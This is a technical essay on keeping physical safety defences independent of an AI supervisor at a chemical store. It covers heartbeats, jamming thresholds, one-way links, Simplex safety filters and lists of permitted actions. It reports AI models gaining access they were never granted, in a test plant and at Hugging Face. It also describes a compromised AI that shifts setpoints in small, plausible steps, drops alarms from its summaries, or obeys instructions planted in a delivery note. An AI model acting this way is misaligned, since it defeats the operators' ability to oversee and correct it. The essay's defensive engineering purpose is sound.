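A safety layer also turns most network faults into spurious activations. It doesn't make the network more reliable, so a plant with a poor network shuts down often, and staff may be tempted to lengthen the timer so much that it no longer protects anyone.

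### When silence looks like safety

Suppose the store's outside door has a wireless contact that sends a message only when the door opens. If a thief switches on a jammer and forces the lock, the guard's alarm panel receives nothing, just as it would if the door had stayed shut. Jamming can cause a missed activation in this way whenever the receiver is designed to treat a lack of messages as normal.

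Public evidence of missed alarms is harder to find than evidence of false alarms, because an alarm that never sounds may leave nothing to investigate. Interference with the radar at Caracas is one of several disputed explanations for why the air defences did not stop the raid.

The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a regular message whose absence indicates that the link or the sender has failed. Heartbeats limit how long jamming can go unnoticed, but each one uses energy, which is limited in a battery-powered sensor. If the door contact reports only once an hour to save its battery, a thief could jam it for up to an hour before the panel notices. The panel can detect jamming sooner if it also measures the radio noise on its channel and raises an alert when the noise is unusually strong, although a reactive jammer, which stays quiet most of the time, is harder to detect this way.

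A wired alarm line can use electric current to show that the wire is intact. In a supervised line, the panel constantly measures the wire's resistance, and small resistors at the far end give each state a different value, such as 1,000 ohms for a closed door and 2,000 for an open one. If someone cuts the wire, the current stops, and if someone joins the two conductors, the resistance falls almost to zero, so the panel can tell either fault from a closed door. It can't tell the original resistor from another of the same value, so lines at sites with more determined intruders should carry authenticated messages.

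Failures in satellite timing can be harder to notice. Many networks take the time from navigation satellites, whose signals are very weak when they reach the ground. If the store's alarm panel rejected every message more than two seconds old, a spoofed signal that set its clock three seconds ahead would make it reject every genuine alarm. If the signal were jammed instead, the panel would have to rely on its own clock. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by perhaps a second a day, so the panel might start rejecting genuine alarms after two days, when nobody connects the problem with the jamming any more. The panel could avoid this by checking message counters instead of the time. It should also raise an alert when the satellite time and its own clock disagree, rather than adopting the satellite time.

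When readings stop arriving, software often fills the gap with the last known value or with zero. If the gas detectors' link fails while the reading is 4%, the store's supervisor might keep receiving 4% for hours and leave the fan slow. The interface should pass on "no reading" as a separate state. The AI's designers also need to train and test it with gaps in the readings, because a model trained only on complete data may behave unpredictably when some is missing.

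### How many messages a controller needs

Only some processes can survive long gaps in communication. In an unstable process, a small deviation grows unless something corrects it, as in a chemical reactor where the reaction gives off heat and the heat speeds up the reaction. Suppose any error in the controller's temperature estimate grows by a factor a in each step without a new reading.

Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, studied the best possible estimate when each reading arrives with probability λ, independently of the others. They showed that there is a sharp threshold. For a process with one measured quantity, the average squared error stays bounded only if

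λ > 1 − 1/a²

A missed reading multiplies the squared error by a², while a reading that arrives brings the error back to a small value. On average, each step therefore multiplies the old squared error by (1 − λ)a². Past errors shrink if this factor is less than 1 and accumulate otherwise.

With a growth factor of a = 1.2, the threshold is 1 − 1/1.44, or about 31%. Sinopoli and colleagues simulated a process with a growth factor of 1.25, which has a threshold of 36%. The error grew dramatically when 30% of the readings arrived, and they found a marked change when the arrival rate passed the threshold and reached 40%.

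A link just above the threshold isn't good enough in practice. The table shows the typical error for a = 1.2, relative to the error when every reading arrives, assuming the readings are accurate.

| Readings that arrive | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.9 |
| 35% | 4.0 |
| 30% | Grows without limit |

The threshold also depends on whether one averages the error or its square. *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) points out that the two have different critical probabilities. For the average error, the same reasoning gives 1 − 1/a, or 17% for a = 1.2. At 25%, the average error would stay finite, but the average squared error would not, because rare long gaps dominate it. Neither threshold measures how often the error will exceed the distance to a dangerous temperature, which matters more to an engineer.

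Vapour in the chemical store is stable in this sense. It rises to a level that depends on evaporation and ventilation, then stays there, so the error in the supervisor's estimate would remain bounded even if no reading ever arrived. This does not make the store safe, because the vapour could settle at an explosive level.

Losses in real networks also tend to come in bursts, so the average loss rate is a poor guide to whether a link is fit for control. Mo and Sinopoli (2012), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, analysed links that switch between good and bad periods. In the simplest version, every message gets through in a good period and none in a bad one, and the requirement is that the link recovers quickly enough. With a = 1.2, its chance of recovering at each step must be above 31%. A link with only a 20% chance, and so an average outage of five steps, would fail this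 test even if it delivered 95% of its messages.

### When an attacker chooses the losses

An attacker can do more damage by causing losses in a row than by scattering them at random. With a = 1.2, ten separate losses each raise the error by 20%, but ten in a row raise it to about six times its starting value. *Optimal Denial-of-Service Attack Energy Management over an SINR-Based Network* models a jammer with limited energy choosing when to use it to do the most damage, either on average or at one final moment. The final moment could be the minute when a drum is nearly full.

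Feng and Tesi (2017), in *Networked Systems under Denial-of-Service*, drop the probabilities altogether and limit only how long and how often the attacker jams. Messages leave at intervals of Δ. In the long run, the jammer is on for at most a share 1/T of the time, and its bursts start on average at least τ apart. A well-designed controller can keep the process stable against every such attack if

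1/T + Δ/τ < 1

The second term is there because even a very short burst can destroy a whole message. If a link sends ten messages a second, Δ is 0.1 seconds. A jammer that is on 20% of the time, in bursts that start a second apart, then gives 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, well within the limit. But a jammer that sends one extremely short pulse at the moment of each message reaches 1 and blocks every message, even though it is off nearly all the time. Sending messages at irregular, secret times would make such pulses harder to aim, but it doesn't help against a reactive jammer fast enough to hit a message already in the air.

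Stability is a weak guarantee here because the theorem only requires the error to have a limit, which can be very large. In the model, the attacker can save up jamming time and use it all at once. If the attacker in the example can save up ten seconds, the longest gap between messages can be about 14.5 seconds, or 145 steps. Over that gap, an error that grows by 20% per step would become roughly 300 billion times as large. The system would still count as stable under the theorem, but a real reactor would have burst long before then. For a fast unstable process, the designer needs a shutdown that works without the link.

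Feng and Tesi get their best result with the controller beside the actuators, so that an attacker can block only the sensor readings. The controller then uses a model of the process to estimate the missing ones. If the controller has to be somewhere else, it can send a series of planned commands in each message, which the actuator stores and carries out during an outage. With longer plans, this performs almost as well as a local controller. Both arrangements depend on a good model of the process, and neither can react to something new, such as a spill, until a reading gets through.

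### How many missed heartbeats should cause a trip

The designer of a heartbeat has to decide how much silence to tolerate. A short limit detects a failed link quickly but also reacts to ordinary losses. Suppose that a device sends ten heartbeats a second, that 1% of them disappear at random, and that the receiver trips after n misses in a row. It sends 864,000 heartbeats a day, so the expected number of false trips per day is about

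864,000 × 0.99 × 0.01ⁿ

(The factor 0.99 counts only runs that start after a heartbeat has arrived, so that a long run doesn't count more than once.)

The last column of the table has the same average loss of 1%, but here half of all losses are followed by another loss.

| Misses before a trip | Time to detect a failed link | False trips with random losses | False trips with bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
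| 2 | 0.2 s | 86 a day | 2,160 a day |
| 3 | 0.3 s | Nearly one a day | 1,080 a day |
| 4 | 0.4 s | About three a year | 540 a day |
| 5 | 0.5 s | One in about 30 years | 270 a day |
| 27 | 2.7 s | Practically never | One in about 40 years |

If losses are random, waiting another fifth of a second makes daily trips so rare that most staff would never see one, but if losses come in bursts, the same setting would trip the equipment about every five minutes. Engineers therefore need to measure how long outages last on the actual link, preferably over several weeks, because a test on Monday would miss interference from a welding machine used only on Fridays.

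The process sets the upper limit on how long a PLC can wait. Vapour levels in the store change over minutes, so the fan's PLC can wait 30 seconds without much risk. If the pump delivers two litres of solvent a second and a hose has come loose, about five litres will spill in 2.7 seconds and 60 litres in 30 seconds. The pump should therefore have a shorter limit than the fan, and it should be connected by cable if its radio link can't meet that limit.

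The receiver could warn the operators after three seconds but wait until 30 seconds to act, which gives short bursts of interference time to pass. The heartbeat should not be formatted as an alarm with the numbers left blank, or the store could repeat NORAD's mistake.

Staff who know that a jammer can cause trips on purpose have a reason to search for the source before they disable the heartbeat.

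### What each defence should do when its link fails

Designers choose between fail-safe and fail-secure for devices that break or lose power, but a device that has lost only its link can still act. The table gives one reasonable set of choices for the store.

| Link that fails | What happens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI supervisor to the fan's PLC | The PLC returns to the fixed target of 10% | Some electricity, and no extra ventilation before deliveries |
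| Gas detectors to the fan's PLC | The fan runs at a fixed high speed, unless there is a fire alarm | Electricity and noise |
| One of the SIS's two gas detectors | The SIS carries on with the other and alerts staff, then stops the pump if nobody repairs it within an hour | An hour with less protection |
| Both of the SIS's gas detectors | The SIS stops the pump and starts the emergency fan | Lost production |
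| SIS to the pump | The pump stops, because it needs a continuous signal to run | Lost production |
| Door controller to the outside lock | The lock stays shut, and the push bar inside still works | Somebody has to bring a key |
| Cameras to the guard | The cameras record locally, and the guard goes to look | The guard leaves the desk |
| Door alarm to the guard's panel | The panel treats the silence as an alarm | False alarms in bad radio conditions |

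These choices leave an attacker little to gain from jamming. Blocking every link at the store leaves the fan running, the pump stopped, the door locked and a guard on the way. The cameras are probably the weakest point, since a thief could jam them to lure the guard to the wrong side of the site. Unlike a better radio, a second guard or a random patrol helps with that.

The fan's response to a lost link is the hardest to decide, because high speed could feed a fire, and the PLC can't detect a fire if the fire alarm's link has failed too. The fire alarm should therefore be connected to the fan by a supervised cable, separate from the detectors' network. If the PLC loses both links, running the fan seems better in a store where vapour is the more common hazard, but the fire service might disagree, so the owner should settle this with them in advance.

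The supervisor's link could also use Feng and Tesi's buffer. The supervisor would send the PLC its targets for the next six hours instead of one at a time, so that a short outage wouldn't interrupt the extra ventilation for a delivery. In their design, the actuator keeps using the last stored command once the plan runs out. For the store, returning to 10% is wiser, because the last command may no longer suit the conditions.

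All of this works only if the equipment can operate locally. The fan's PLC needs its own program, a stored target and a cable to at least one detector. The gas alarm needs a siren in the building that sounds without the network. In the attack on Polish wind and solar farms, the operators lost remote control of the substations, but the farms kept generating.

Local operation has its own drawbacks. Cables cost more than radio, especially across an existing site, and Feng and Tesi acknowledge that a dedicated cable may be too expensive or inflexible for a plant. A local controller also has less information. The fan's PLC receives no data showing that a lorry with forty drums is at the gate, or that readings from the detectors next door are rising as well. Its stored settings can also become outdated without anyone noticing, since staff see them in use only when the link fails. A technician can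 test them by disconnecting the supervisor for an hour and watching the fan.

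## Keeping defences independent of the controller

The fan's PLC can keep the chemical store ventilated when its link to the AI supervisor fails. The store also needs defences that keep working when an attacker has taken over the supervisor or the supervisor's model is wrong. Taking over the AI should not make it possible to disable these defences.

### How much a second layer adds

Suppose the store's SIS fails once in every 100 times that it should act, perhaps because a detector has drifted or the emergency fan has seized. The owner adds a second shutdown that is equally reliable. If the two fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that both fail on the same occasion is

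0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or once in 10,000.

Real layers often have some causes of failure in common. The same technician may calibrate both with the same faulty bottle of test gas, or damp may get into both cabinets. If p is the chance that one layer fails and β is the share of its failures that come from a common cause, both fail with a probability of

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers failures from a common cause, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With p at 1% and β at 10%, the sum is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 1 in 900. The table also shows the effect of a third layer, assuming that a common cause disables every layer at once.

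| Failures with a common cause | Two layers fail together | Three layers fail together |
|---|---|---|
| None | Once in 10,000 | Once in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | Once in 5,000 | Once in 9,900 |
| 5% | Once in 1,700 | Once in 2,000 |
| 10% | Once in 900 | Once in 1,000 |
| All | Once in 100 | Once in 100 |

If 10% of failures have a common cause, adding a third layer of the same kind reduces joint failures only from once in 900 to once in 1,000. Halving that share does more, so the owner should usually pay to make two layers different before buying a third. The 10% is an illustration, and a plant's real figure is hard to measure because joint failures are rare.

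These figures are for accidental faults. If one controller commands both shutdowns, an attacker who takes it over can disable both, so the second layer adds no protection against that attack. The attacker can also create the emergency by stopping the ordinary fan at the same time. If vapour reaches the limit by accident once a year, two layers with 10% common causes would fail to stop it about once in 900 years. But if there is a 1% chance each year that someone takes over the shared controller and uses it this way, attacks alone would cause an unprotected emergency about once a century.

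### Why a safer AI doesn't replace a shutdown

Sinclair Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, makes the general case for independent defences in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (June 2026). AI safety researchers mostly try to make the model trustworthy, for example through training, filters and monitoring. Process safety engineers assume that every operator, controller and sensor will eventually be wrong, and try to keep the process safe when that happens. A runaway chemical reaction does the same damage whether an operator, a software bug or an AI started it.

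Koelemij accepts AI in ordinary control as long as people limit, monitor and validate it and can override it. But he argues that an AI should never both optimise a process and protect it, so it should not be able to change shutdown logic or trip settings, suppress safety functions or bypass safeguards. He expects companies to give AI more authority over hazardous processes to save energy and staff, so he thinks they need to settle these limits now.

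He also describes a compromised AI that keeps working normally while it moves settings, delays maintenance and changes alarm priorities in small, plausible steps. An independent shutdown acts only once the process passes its limit, so it would not stop the supervisor from holding the store's vapour at 35% for weeks. The facility therefore also needs limits on the AI's ordinary commands.

A capable AI model may gain authority that nobody gave it. The models in Booz Allen's test plant had no authority over the equipment until they found a way in, and OpenAI's agents had no permission to enter Hugging Face. Koelemij's summary that authority creates risk, while capability alone does not, therefore seems too simple. This strengthens his case for physical separation, because a model can get around a permission setting more easily than the lack of a physical connection. His argument rests on engineering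 practice rather than incidents, and none of the recorded attacks on facilities tested an independent shutdown against an AI.

### Separate logic, wires and keys

A defence is only as separate from the controller as its least separate part, counting everything from the sensor to the actuator and the tools used to program it. The store's SIS has its own detectors, logic unit and fan. But if the technician uses one laptop to program both the SIS and the fan's PLC, anyone who takes over that laptop can change both. A firewall may not help, because the laptop's connection is legitimate. Eurasia Review's *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File*, an opinion piece, notes that when a firewall allows an authorised connection, it has not checked whether the requested change is legitimate. The store could keep a second laptop for the SIS alone, locked away and never connected to the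 office network.

A hardwired interlock uses no software. The store's pump could draw its power through a contactor, a heavy switch that an electromagnet holds closed. The electromagnet's circuit would pass through an airflow switch in the fan's duct. If the air stops moving, the airflow switch opens, the electromagnet releases the contactor and the pump stops. A broken wire in that circuit would also stop the pump. No message from the supervisor can close the airflow switch, because it responds only to moving air.

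Hardwired interlocks suit simple rules. One that detects only airflow, for example, can't distinguish air containing 5% vapour from air containing 50%. An electrician has to rewire the interlock when the process changes. Anyone with access to the cabinet can bypass it with a short piece of wire, so somebody has to inspect and test it.

A mechanical limiter works in a similar way. On a freezer, it might be a simple thermostat that cuts power to the defrost heater above a certain temperature, whatever the controller commands. Health-ISAC, which shares information about cyber threats among healthcare organisations, recommended mechanical limiters and independent temperature alarms after the attack on the French blood service, according to UA.News' *Health ISAC warns medical facilities after attack on French blood bank*.

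A physical key can keep new programs out of a controller, although the key switch in the TRITON attack could not have removed a program that was already installed. The store could also require a key to bypass the SIS. Turning the key would light a lamp at the guard's desk, and a timer would end the bypass after an hour in case the technician forgot. The guard should keep the key, because a technician with both the laptop and the key can disable the SIS alone.

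### One-way links, power and passwords

The supervisor can use the SIS's gas readings, but an ordinary network connection that delivers them also carries messages back to the SIS. An attacker might use this return path to change a setting or exploit a software flaw. The opinion piece in Eurasia Review similarly argues that an account for monitoring a device should not also be able to reprogram it.

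A one-way link, often called a data diode, removes the return path from the supervisor to the SIS. The SIS's end of an optical fibre has a light transmitter, and the supervisor's end has only a receiver. Even with a stolen password, an attacker at the supervisor's end can't send anything back over the link, because that end has no transmitter.

Because the link is one-way, the safety instrumented system (SIS) can't find out whether its data arrived, so it has to send each reading several times with a counter that lets the supervisor notice gaps. The supplier can no longer adjust the SIS remotely through this link and has to send someone. If the owner then adds an ordinary connection for maintenance, the one-way link no longer protects much.

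The store's two fans need separate power supplies too, so that one cut cable can't stop both. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines a reactor's alternate power source as one that has little chance of failing from the same cause as the other supplies and is not normally connected to them. The store's emergency fan could have its own small generator or battery, with a cable that takes a different route.

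Cable routes also matter in a fire. US fire protection rules for reactors, reproduced by CustomsMobile, require that a single fire leave undamaged one set of the equipment needed for hot shutdown (when the reactor has stopped but is still hot). This would be hard to achieve if two sets of cables ran in the same tray.

A shared password system can be a common cause of failure that is harder to see than a shared cable. Many companies keep all their accounts in one central directory. If both the supervisor and the SIS check passwords there, an attacker who takes over the directory can log in to both. The SIS should have its own accounts, though staff then have to remember to delete a former colleague's access in two places.

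### A monitor that takes its own measurements

The attack on French supermarkets in October 2026 affected about 700 stores, according to The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail*. Conventional controllers ran the refrigeration, and there is no public evidence that the attackers used AI. They made the equipment defrost for far too long. In some cases they extended the cycle from one hour to eight to delay the alarm, according to Okezone's *Hacker Retas Pendingin Supermarket di Seluruh Prancis, Kerugian Ratusan Miliar Rupiah* (2026), which relays French media reports. The alarms presumably allowed for some warming during a defrost.

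In Khaleej Times' *Could a French supermarket-type cyberattack happen in the UAE?* (2026), Prabhu Ramachandran, head of the building software company Facilio, says a major weakness was that the same controller carried out the commands and reported whether the equipment was working. He recommends separate software that learns what is normal across many sites. Such software could detect a defrost that lasts all night, even if the controller's own alarm doesn't.

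But this works only if the controller reports accurate readings. Two months before the French attack, the security company Claroty showed that a compromised Danfoss refrigeration controller could stop the cooling while reporting false temperatures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major French Supermarket Chains Hit by Cyber-Attack*. Analysis software would probably find nothing unusual in those temperatures. A separate thermometer would help more than better analysis of the same data, and a different kind of sensor may help further, for the reasons given for the gas detectors.

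A separate monitor also has to warn early enough. Monitoring teams alerted one Intermarché manager in Normandy on the morning of the attack, but he found his freezers heating at 40°C and had to throw away €3,000 of products. Help Net Security's *Cyberattack hits French blood banks* (2026) reports that the French blood service's alarms gave enough warning to save its stocks, but it isn't publicly known whether those alarms were independent of the compromised equipment.

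A second AI can check the first, but two copies of the same model may make the same mistake, and both could follow the same malicious instruction in a delivery note, so β in the formula above could be close to 100%. Although much simpler, a battery-powered gas alarm with its own detector and siren is a better second layer for the store.

### Two alarm stations at nuclear plants

US nuclear power plants must apply the principle of independence to physical security, under a rule that concerns people and conventional alarms, not AI. The eCFR's *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors* (version current in July 2026) requires alarms and camera images to appear simultaneously in at least two on-site alarm stations, both staffed around the clock. The plant must ensure that no single act can disable both stations.

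If one station is lost, the other must still be able to detect and assess alarms, start a response, call for outside help and direct the guards. The alarm lines must check themselves and reveal tampering, and the system must report when part of it fails or switches to backup power. Operators in both stations must also know how each alarm was resolved. At Kenwood High School, the principal called the school's police officer because she had missed how an alarm was resolved.

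The rule also requires two-person release. An operator in one station must not be able to change the status of a detector, or deactivate a lock at the entrance to a protected area, without the knowledge and agreement of the operator in the other station. Either operator can still call for help alone, because the requirement covers only actions that weaken a defence.

Requiring two people to approve a request helps only if they judge it separately. If each operator wrongly approves one request in 20, two independent operators will both wrongly approve one in 400, but the rate stays at one in 20 if the second always trusts the first. An AI supervisor should not count as one of the two, particularly if the human operator relies on its summary.

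The single-act rule covers only acts within the threat that the regulations define, so two coordinated attacks might still disable both stations. Only newer plants must build the second station to the full standard of the central one. The US Department of Energy applies the same idea to its own sites. Its *Secondary Alarm System* defines the backup as a continuously staffed and physically separate place, so that a single act cannot remove the ability to call for help or respond.

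In June 2026 the NRC proposed replacing many detailed security requirements for reactors with performance goals (*Modernizing Security Requirements*, 2026). It estimated that the whole package, which also covers drug testing and other matters, would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists objects that plants could replace their own armed guards with local police, who might arrive too late. The single-act rule is already close to a performance goal, since it states what has to survive and leaves much of the design to the plant.

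An earlier NRC draft would have let some plants put one of their two alarm stations off-site. An off-site station would survive a fire or an armed attack at the plant, but it would depend on a communication link that an attacker could cut or jam.

### The single-act test at the store

The chemical store can't afford two alarm stations of its own. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time people before covering holidays and illness. The owner could instead pay a monitoring company to receive the same alarms over a separate mobile connection. If the guard wanted to switch off a detector or release the outside door at night, someone at that company would have to agree.

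The test itself costs little. The owner lists single events that could disable several things at once and checks what would be left.

| Single event | What the store loses | What would keep a defence working |
|---|---|---|
| Someone takes over the AI supervisor | Ordinary ventilation and reliable advice to the guard | The SIS, which the supervisor can't change |
| Someone takes over the technician's laptop | The SIS, and ordinary ventilation if the laptop also programs the fan's PLC | A separate laptop for each, and the battery-powered gas alarm |
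| A digger cuts the power cable | Both fans | Separate power for the emergency fan |
| A fire or an intruder puts the guard's desk out of action | Camera pictures and door alarms | The monitoring company |
| The store changes solvent without recalibration | Accurate readings from all the gas detectors | The airflow interlock, though only if the fan stops |

The last row shows that some common causes are hard to remove. The airflow interlock would not protect against a leak too large for a working fan to handle, so the rule to recalibrate before a new solvent arrives is still necessary.

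### What the AI can do with read access alone

Keeping a defence separate from the controller has disadvantages. A single system for both control and protection would need fewer sensors, cabinets and spare parts. It might recognise a false alarm before the alarm stopped production, and it could act on a developing problem sooner than a fixed limit would. Much of this benefit remains if the AI can read the state of a defence but not change it.

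Keeping the SIS independent of the AI supervisor preserves almost all of the benefit of faster response. If the SIS's detectors show 25% vapour and the reading is rising by 3 points a minute, the supervisor can calculate that it will reach 40% in five minutes. It can then speed up the ordinary fan and warn the staff straight away, without any authority over the SIS. The AI at Yokkaichi saved steam while the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active. This shows that AI can be useful without being integrated with the defences, though integration could still bring further gains.

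Some of the reduction in false trips survives too. The supervisor can notice that one of the SIS's detectors reads steadily higher than the others and ask a technician to recalibrate it. But it can't cancel a trip that is already happening. Suppose either of the SIS's two detectors can trip it, and each gives a false high reading once a year, making two false trips. An AI with a veto that recognised 90% of them would reduce this to one every five years. If it also wrongly cancelled one real trip in 100, the chance of failure in a real emergency would be

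1 − 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.02

so the SIS would fail about once in 50 emergencies instead of once in 100. An attacker who controlled the AI could cancel every trip.

A third detector is a safer way to get the same benefit. The SIS would trip only when two of the three agreed. If false readings last an hour each and occur independently, two would overlap only about once in 1,500 years. However, an open drum near all three could still cause a false trip, and an attacker who falsified the readings of two detectors could override the third.

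Cost is the weakest part of the case for integration. The supervisor can use the SIS's readings for analysis, which saves buying extra detectors. But if the ordinary fan relied only on those detectors, a single drift could give both control and shutdown false readings, so the store still needs two sets. Separation is probably cheapest in a new building. The NRC notes that including security features early in a design can be significantly more efficient and cost-effective than adding them later.

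The owner can compare the extra cost of independent defences with the risk they remove. If a major fire would cost $5 million and there is a 1% chance each year that someone takes over a shared controller and causes one, preventing this is worth up to $50,000 a year. At a site that stores only a few drums of a harmless material, the integrated system might be the better choice by the same calculation.

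Read access also carries some risk. An attacker who has taken over the supervisor could see when the SIS is in bypass and choose that moment to stop the fan. In *PLCBench*, agents that saw more of the process's internal state were more successful. Hiding the bypass from the supervisor would have a drawback too, because a properly working supervisor should be more cautious during a test. It is simpler to stop filling drums whenever the SIS is in bypass.

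The guard should also receive alarms directly from the SIS. If they arrive only through the supervisor's summary, a faulty or compromised AI could leave one out, and the guard would not respond even though nobody had changed the SIS.

The owner might let the supervisor start the emergency fan but never stop it. This would help if the supervisor detected a leak that the SIS had missed, but a compromised supervisor could start the fan every night until the staff disconnected the fan. The arrangement is also unsuitable for defences that are dangerous when they activate. For example, some fire extinguishing systems flood a room with carbon dioxide, which can suffocate anyone inside, so the supervisor should only be able to raise a warning and not trigger them.

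## Checking an AI's commands before they act

The chemical store's safety instrumented system (SIS) acts only at 40% vapour, so something else has to check the AI supervisor's ordinary commands, such as a target of 35%, before the fan carries them out. Engineers use a safety filter, a simple and separately verified component that blocks or corrects commands. A person can check commands that are rare enough and not too urgent.

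In the examples below, AI controls the cooling in the data centres and buildings, but a human or conventional software flies most of the aircraft. None of the accounts of working systems describes an attack.

### A simple controller behind a capable one

Many systems depend on something that nobody can fully verify. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers after surgery. Nobody can verify that a patient will use the pump correctly, so it has to be safe whatever the patient does. For control systems, Sha's answer is the Simplex design, which combines a capable but unverified controller, a simple verified controller and a switch that selects between them.

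In the store, the AI supervisor would be the capable controller and the fan PLC's fixed rule would be the simple one. On each cycle:

1. Both controllers receive the sensor readings, and each calculates a command.
2. The switch predicts the state that the process would reach under the capable controller's command.
3. If the simple controller could still keep the process safe from that state, the switch passes the command on.
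4. Otherwise, the switch sends the simple controller's command instead.

The third step has to check that the simple controller could still keep the process within its limit after the command, as well as that the process would be within it. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit the wall but can no longer stop in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) uses the term "recoverable" for states that leave the simple controller enough time to keep the system safe, given its inertia. Suppose the store's owner wants to keep the vapour below 30%, a leak raises it by 3 points a minute, and the fan needs four minutes to stop the rise. The switch then has to act before the vapour reaches 18%, because the level can rise another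 12 points before the fan stops it.

In May 2016, a system of this kind saved an F-16 student pilot, who was the unverified controller in this case. He lost consciousness in a tight turn, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

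The switch makes the same check whether a dangerous command results from a model error, a hidden trigger or a poisoned delivery note. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) uses the design to protect drones from attacks for this reason. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers don't have to verify the switch again when they change the capable controller, which is useful for AI models that a supplier retrains. But they don't regard the switch as a substitute for having some confidence in the capable controller.

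The designer also has to decide when the capable controller gets control back. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a design that returns control once the system is safe and stable. If the condition is too easy to meet, control can switch back and forth rapidly and wear out the equipment. The store could require the vapour to stay below 12% for half an hour before control returns. After a second switch on the same day, a person should find the cause before the supervisor resumes control, because a compromised supervisor would repeat the dangerous command.

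For some processes, even the backup controller is too complex to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification with checks during operation. Before the system accepts a command, the backup must produce a plan that leads from the state that command would lead to, to a known safe one. If the backup later fails to find a new plan, the system follows the last good one. One case study used neural networks to control groups of F-16s, presumably in simulation. The method prevented collisions even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

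### Limiting each step

Simplex discards a dangerous command entirely, but a filter can also change it just enough to make it safe. Let h be the distance between the process and its limit. The barrier condition requires that

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now)

where γ, a number above 0 and no greater than 1, is the largest share of the remaining distance that the process may use up in one step.

Suppose a tank overflows at 10 m and the level is 9 m, so h is 1 m. With γ = 0.2, at least 0.8 m must remain after the next step, so the level can rise to 9.2 m at most. If the AI requests a rise of 0.5 m, the filter allows 0.2 m, the permitted value closest to the request. It would pass a request for 0.1 m unchanged.

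At 9.2 m only 0.8 m remains, so the next rise can be at most 0.16 m. After k steps, the remaining distance is at least (1 − γ)ᵏ times the original distance. This lower bound is never negative, and *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) uses that fact to prove that the process stays within its limit. A smaller γ makes the process approach the limit more slowly, as *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains. At 9 m, a γ of 0.05 would allow a rise of only 5 cm, while a γ of 1 would allow the whole remaining metre in one step.

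If the AI keeps requesting 0.5 m, the level reaches 9.89 m after ten steps. A valve that closes slightly late could then cause an overflow, so the limit in the formula should be below the real rim, perhaps at 9.7 m.

The filter makes the smallest possible change at each step, but these changes don't always add up to the smallest total. A drone that flies straight towards an obstacle may need several large corrections close to it, when one small turn earlier would have been enough. In *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to estimate how much correction a flight would still need, and added this estimate to an ordinary filter. They tested it on a simulated quadrotor flying past two spherical obstacles, with conventional software as the pilot. From 100 starting points not used in training, the total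 correction was about 50% lower on average than with the ordinary filter. The improvement was consistent across three separately trained networks.

The network can't override the barrier condition, so a poor estimate leads to larger corrections but not to a collision, provided the filter's model of the aircraft is right. The test provides little evidence about what happens when the model is wrong, because all the controllers used the same simplified model, which assumes the aircraft produces exactly the thrust the software commands.

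### Commands that are only on or off

A filter can't reduce a command that has only two values. Suppose the tank's pump either raises the level by 0.3 m per step or does nothing. At 9 m the barrier condition allows a rise of only 0.2 m, so the pump has to stay off. It can start only at 8.5 m or below, where the condition allows 0.2 × 1.5 m = 0.3 m, so the tank never fills beyond 8.8 m. With a γ of 0.5, the pump could start at up to 9.4 m, but one step could then bring the level within 0.3 m of the rim.

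Other commands, such as arming an intruder alarm, have no limit to measure against. For these, the designer can write a fixed list of permitted actions and have a simple program reject everything else. The list must also state the conditions under which each action is permitted because, as Ma and colleagues point out, the same action can be safe in one physical state and dangerous in another. The table gives a possible list for the store.

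| Item | What the supervisor may do alone | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Fan's vapour target | Set it between 5% and 10% | Four changes an hour |
| Filling pump | Stop it | Only a person can restart it |
| Yard intruder alarm | Arm it | Only if the gate log shows that nobody is inside; only a person can disarm it |
| Warning siren | Sound it | After three times in a day, further warnings go to the guard |
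| Outside door | Nothing | The guard decides |
| SIS | Nothing | Read access only |

The first row prevents the 35% attack, because the fan's PLC would reject any target above 10%. A limit on the rate of change alone would not prevent it, because a supervisor that could raise the target by one point a day would get from 10% to 35% in 25 days. Ma and colleagues make the general point that individually safe actions can add up to an unsafe result. Rate limits are still useful because they protect motors from rapid switching and give staff time to notice that something is wrong.

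The pump and the intruder alarm are examples of unequal authority. The supervisor can arm a defence or stop a hazardous activity, but it can't reverse either action. An attacker who takes over the supervisor can therefore cause false activations but can't disable the defence. Too many false activations might still lead the staff to disable it themselves, so the siren has a daily limit. The fourth warning in a day exceeds this limit but might be real, so the program passes it to the guard instead of discarding it.

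### When arming a defence does harm

Unequal authority assumes that arming is safer than disarming, but locking a door in a fire can kill people. Suppose the company also has an office building where an AI can lock the corridor doors against an intruder. A fire starts, and the camera software classifies someone running from it as an intruder. The AI locks the doors and can't unlock them when the smoke alarm sounds, because it is allowed to arm but not disarm.

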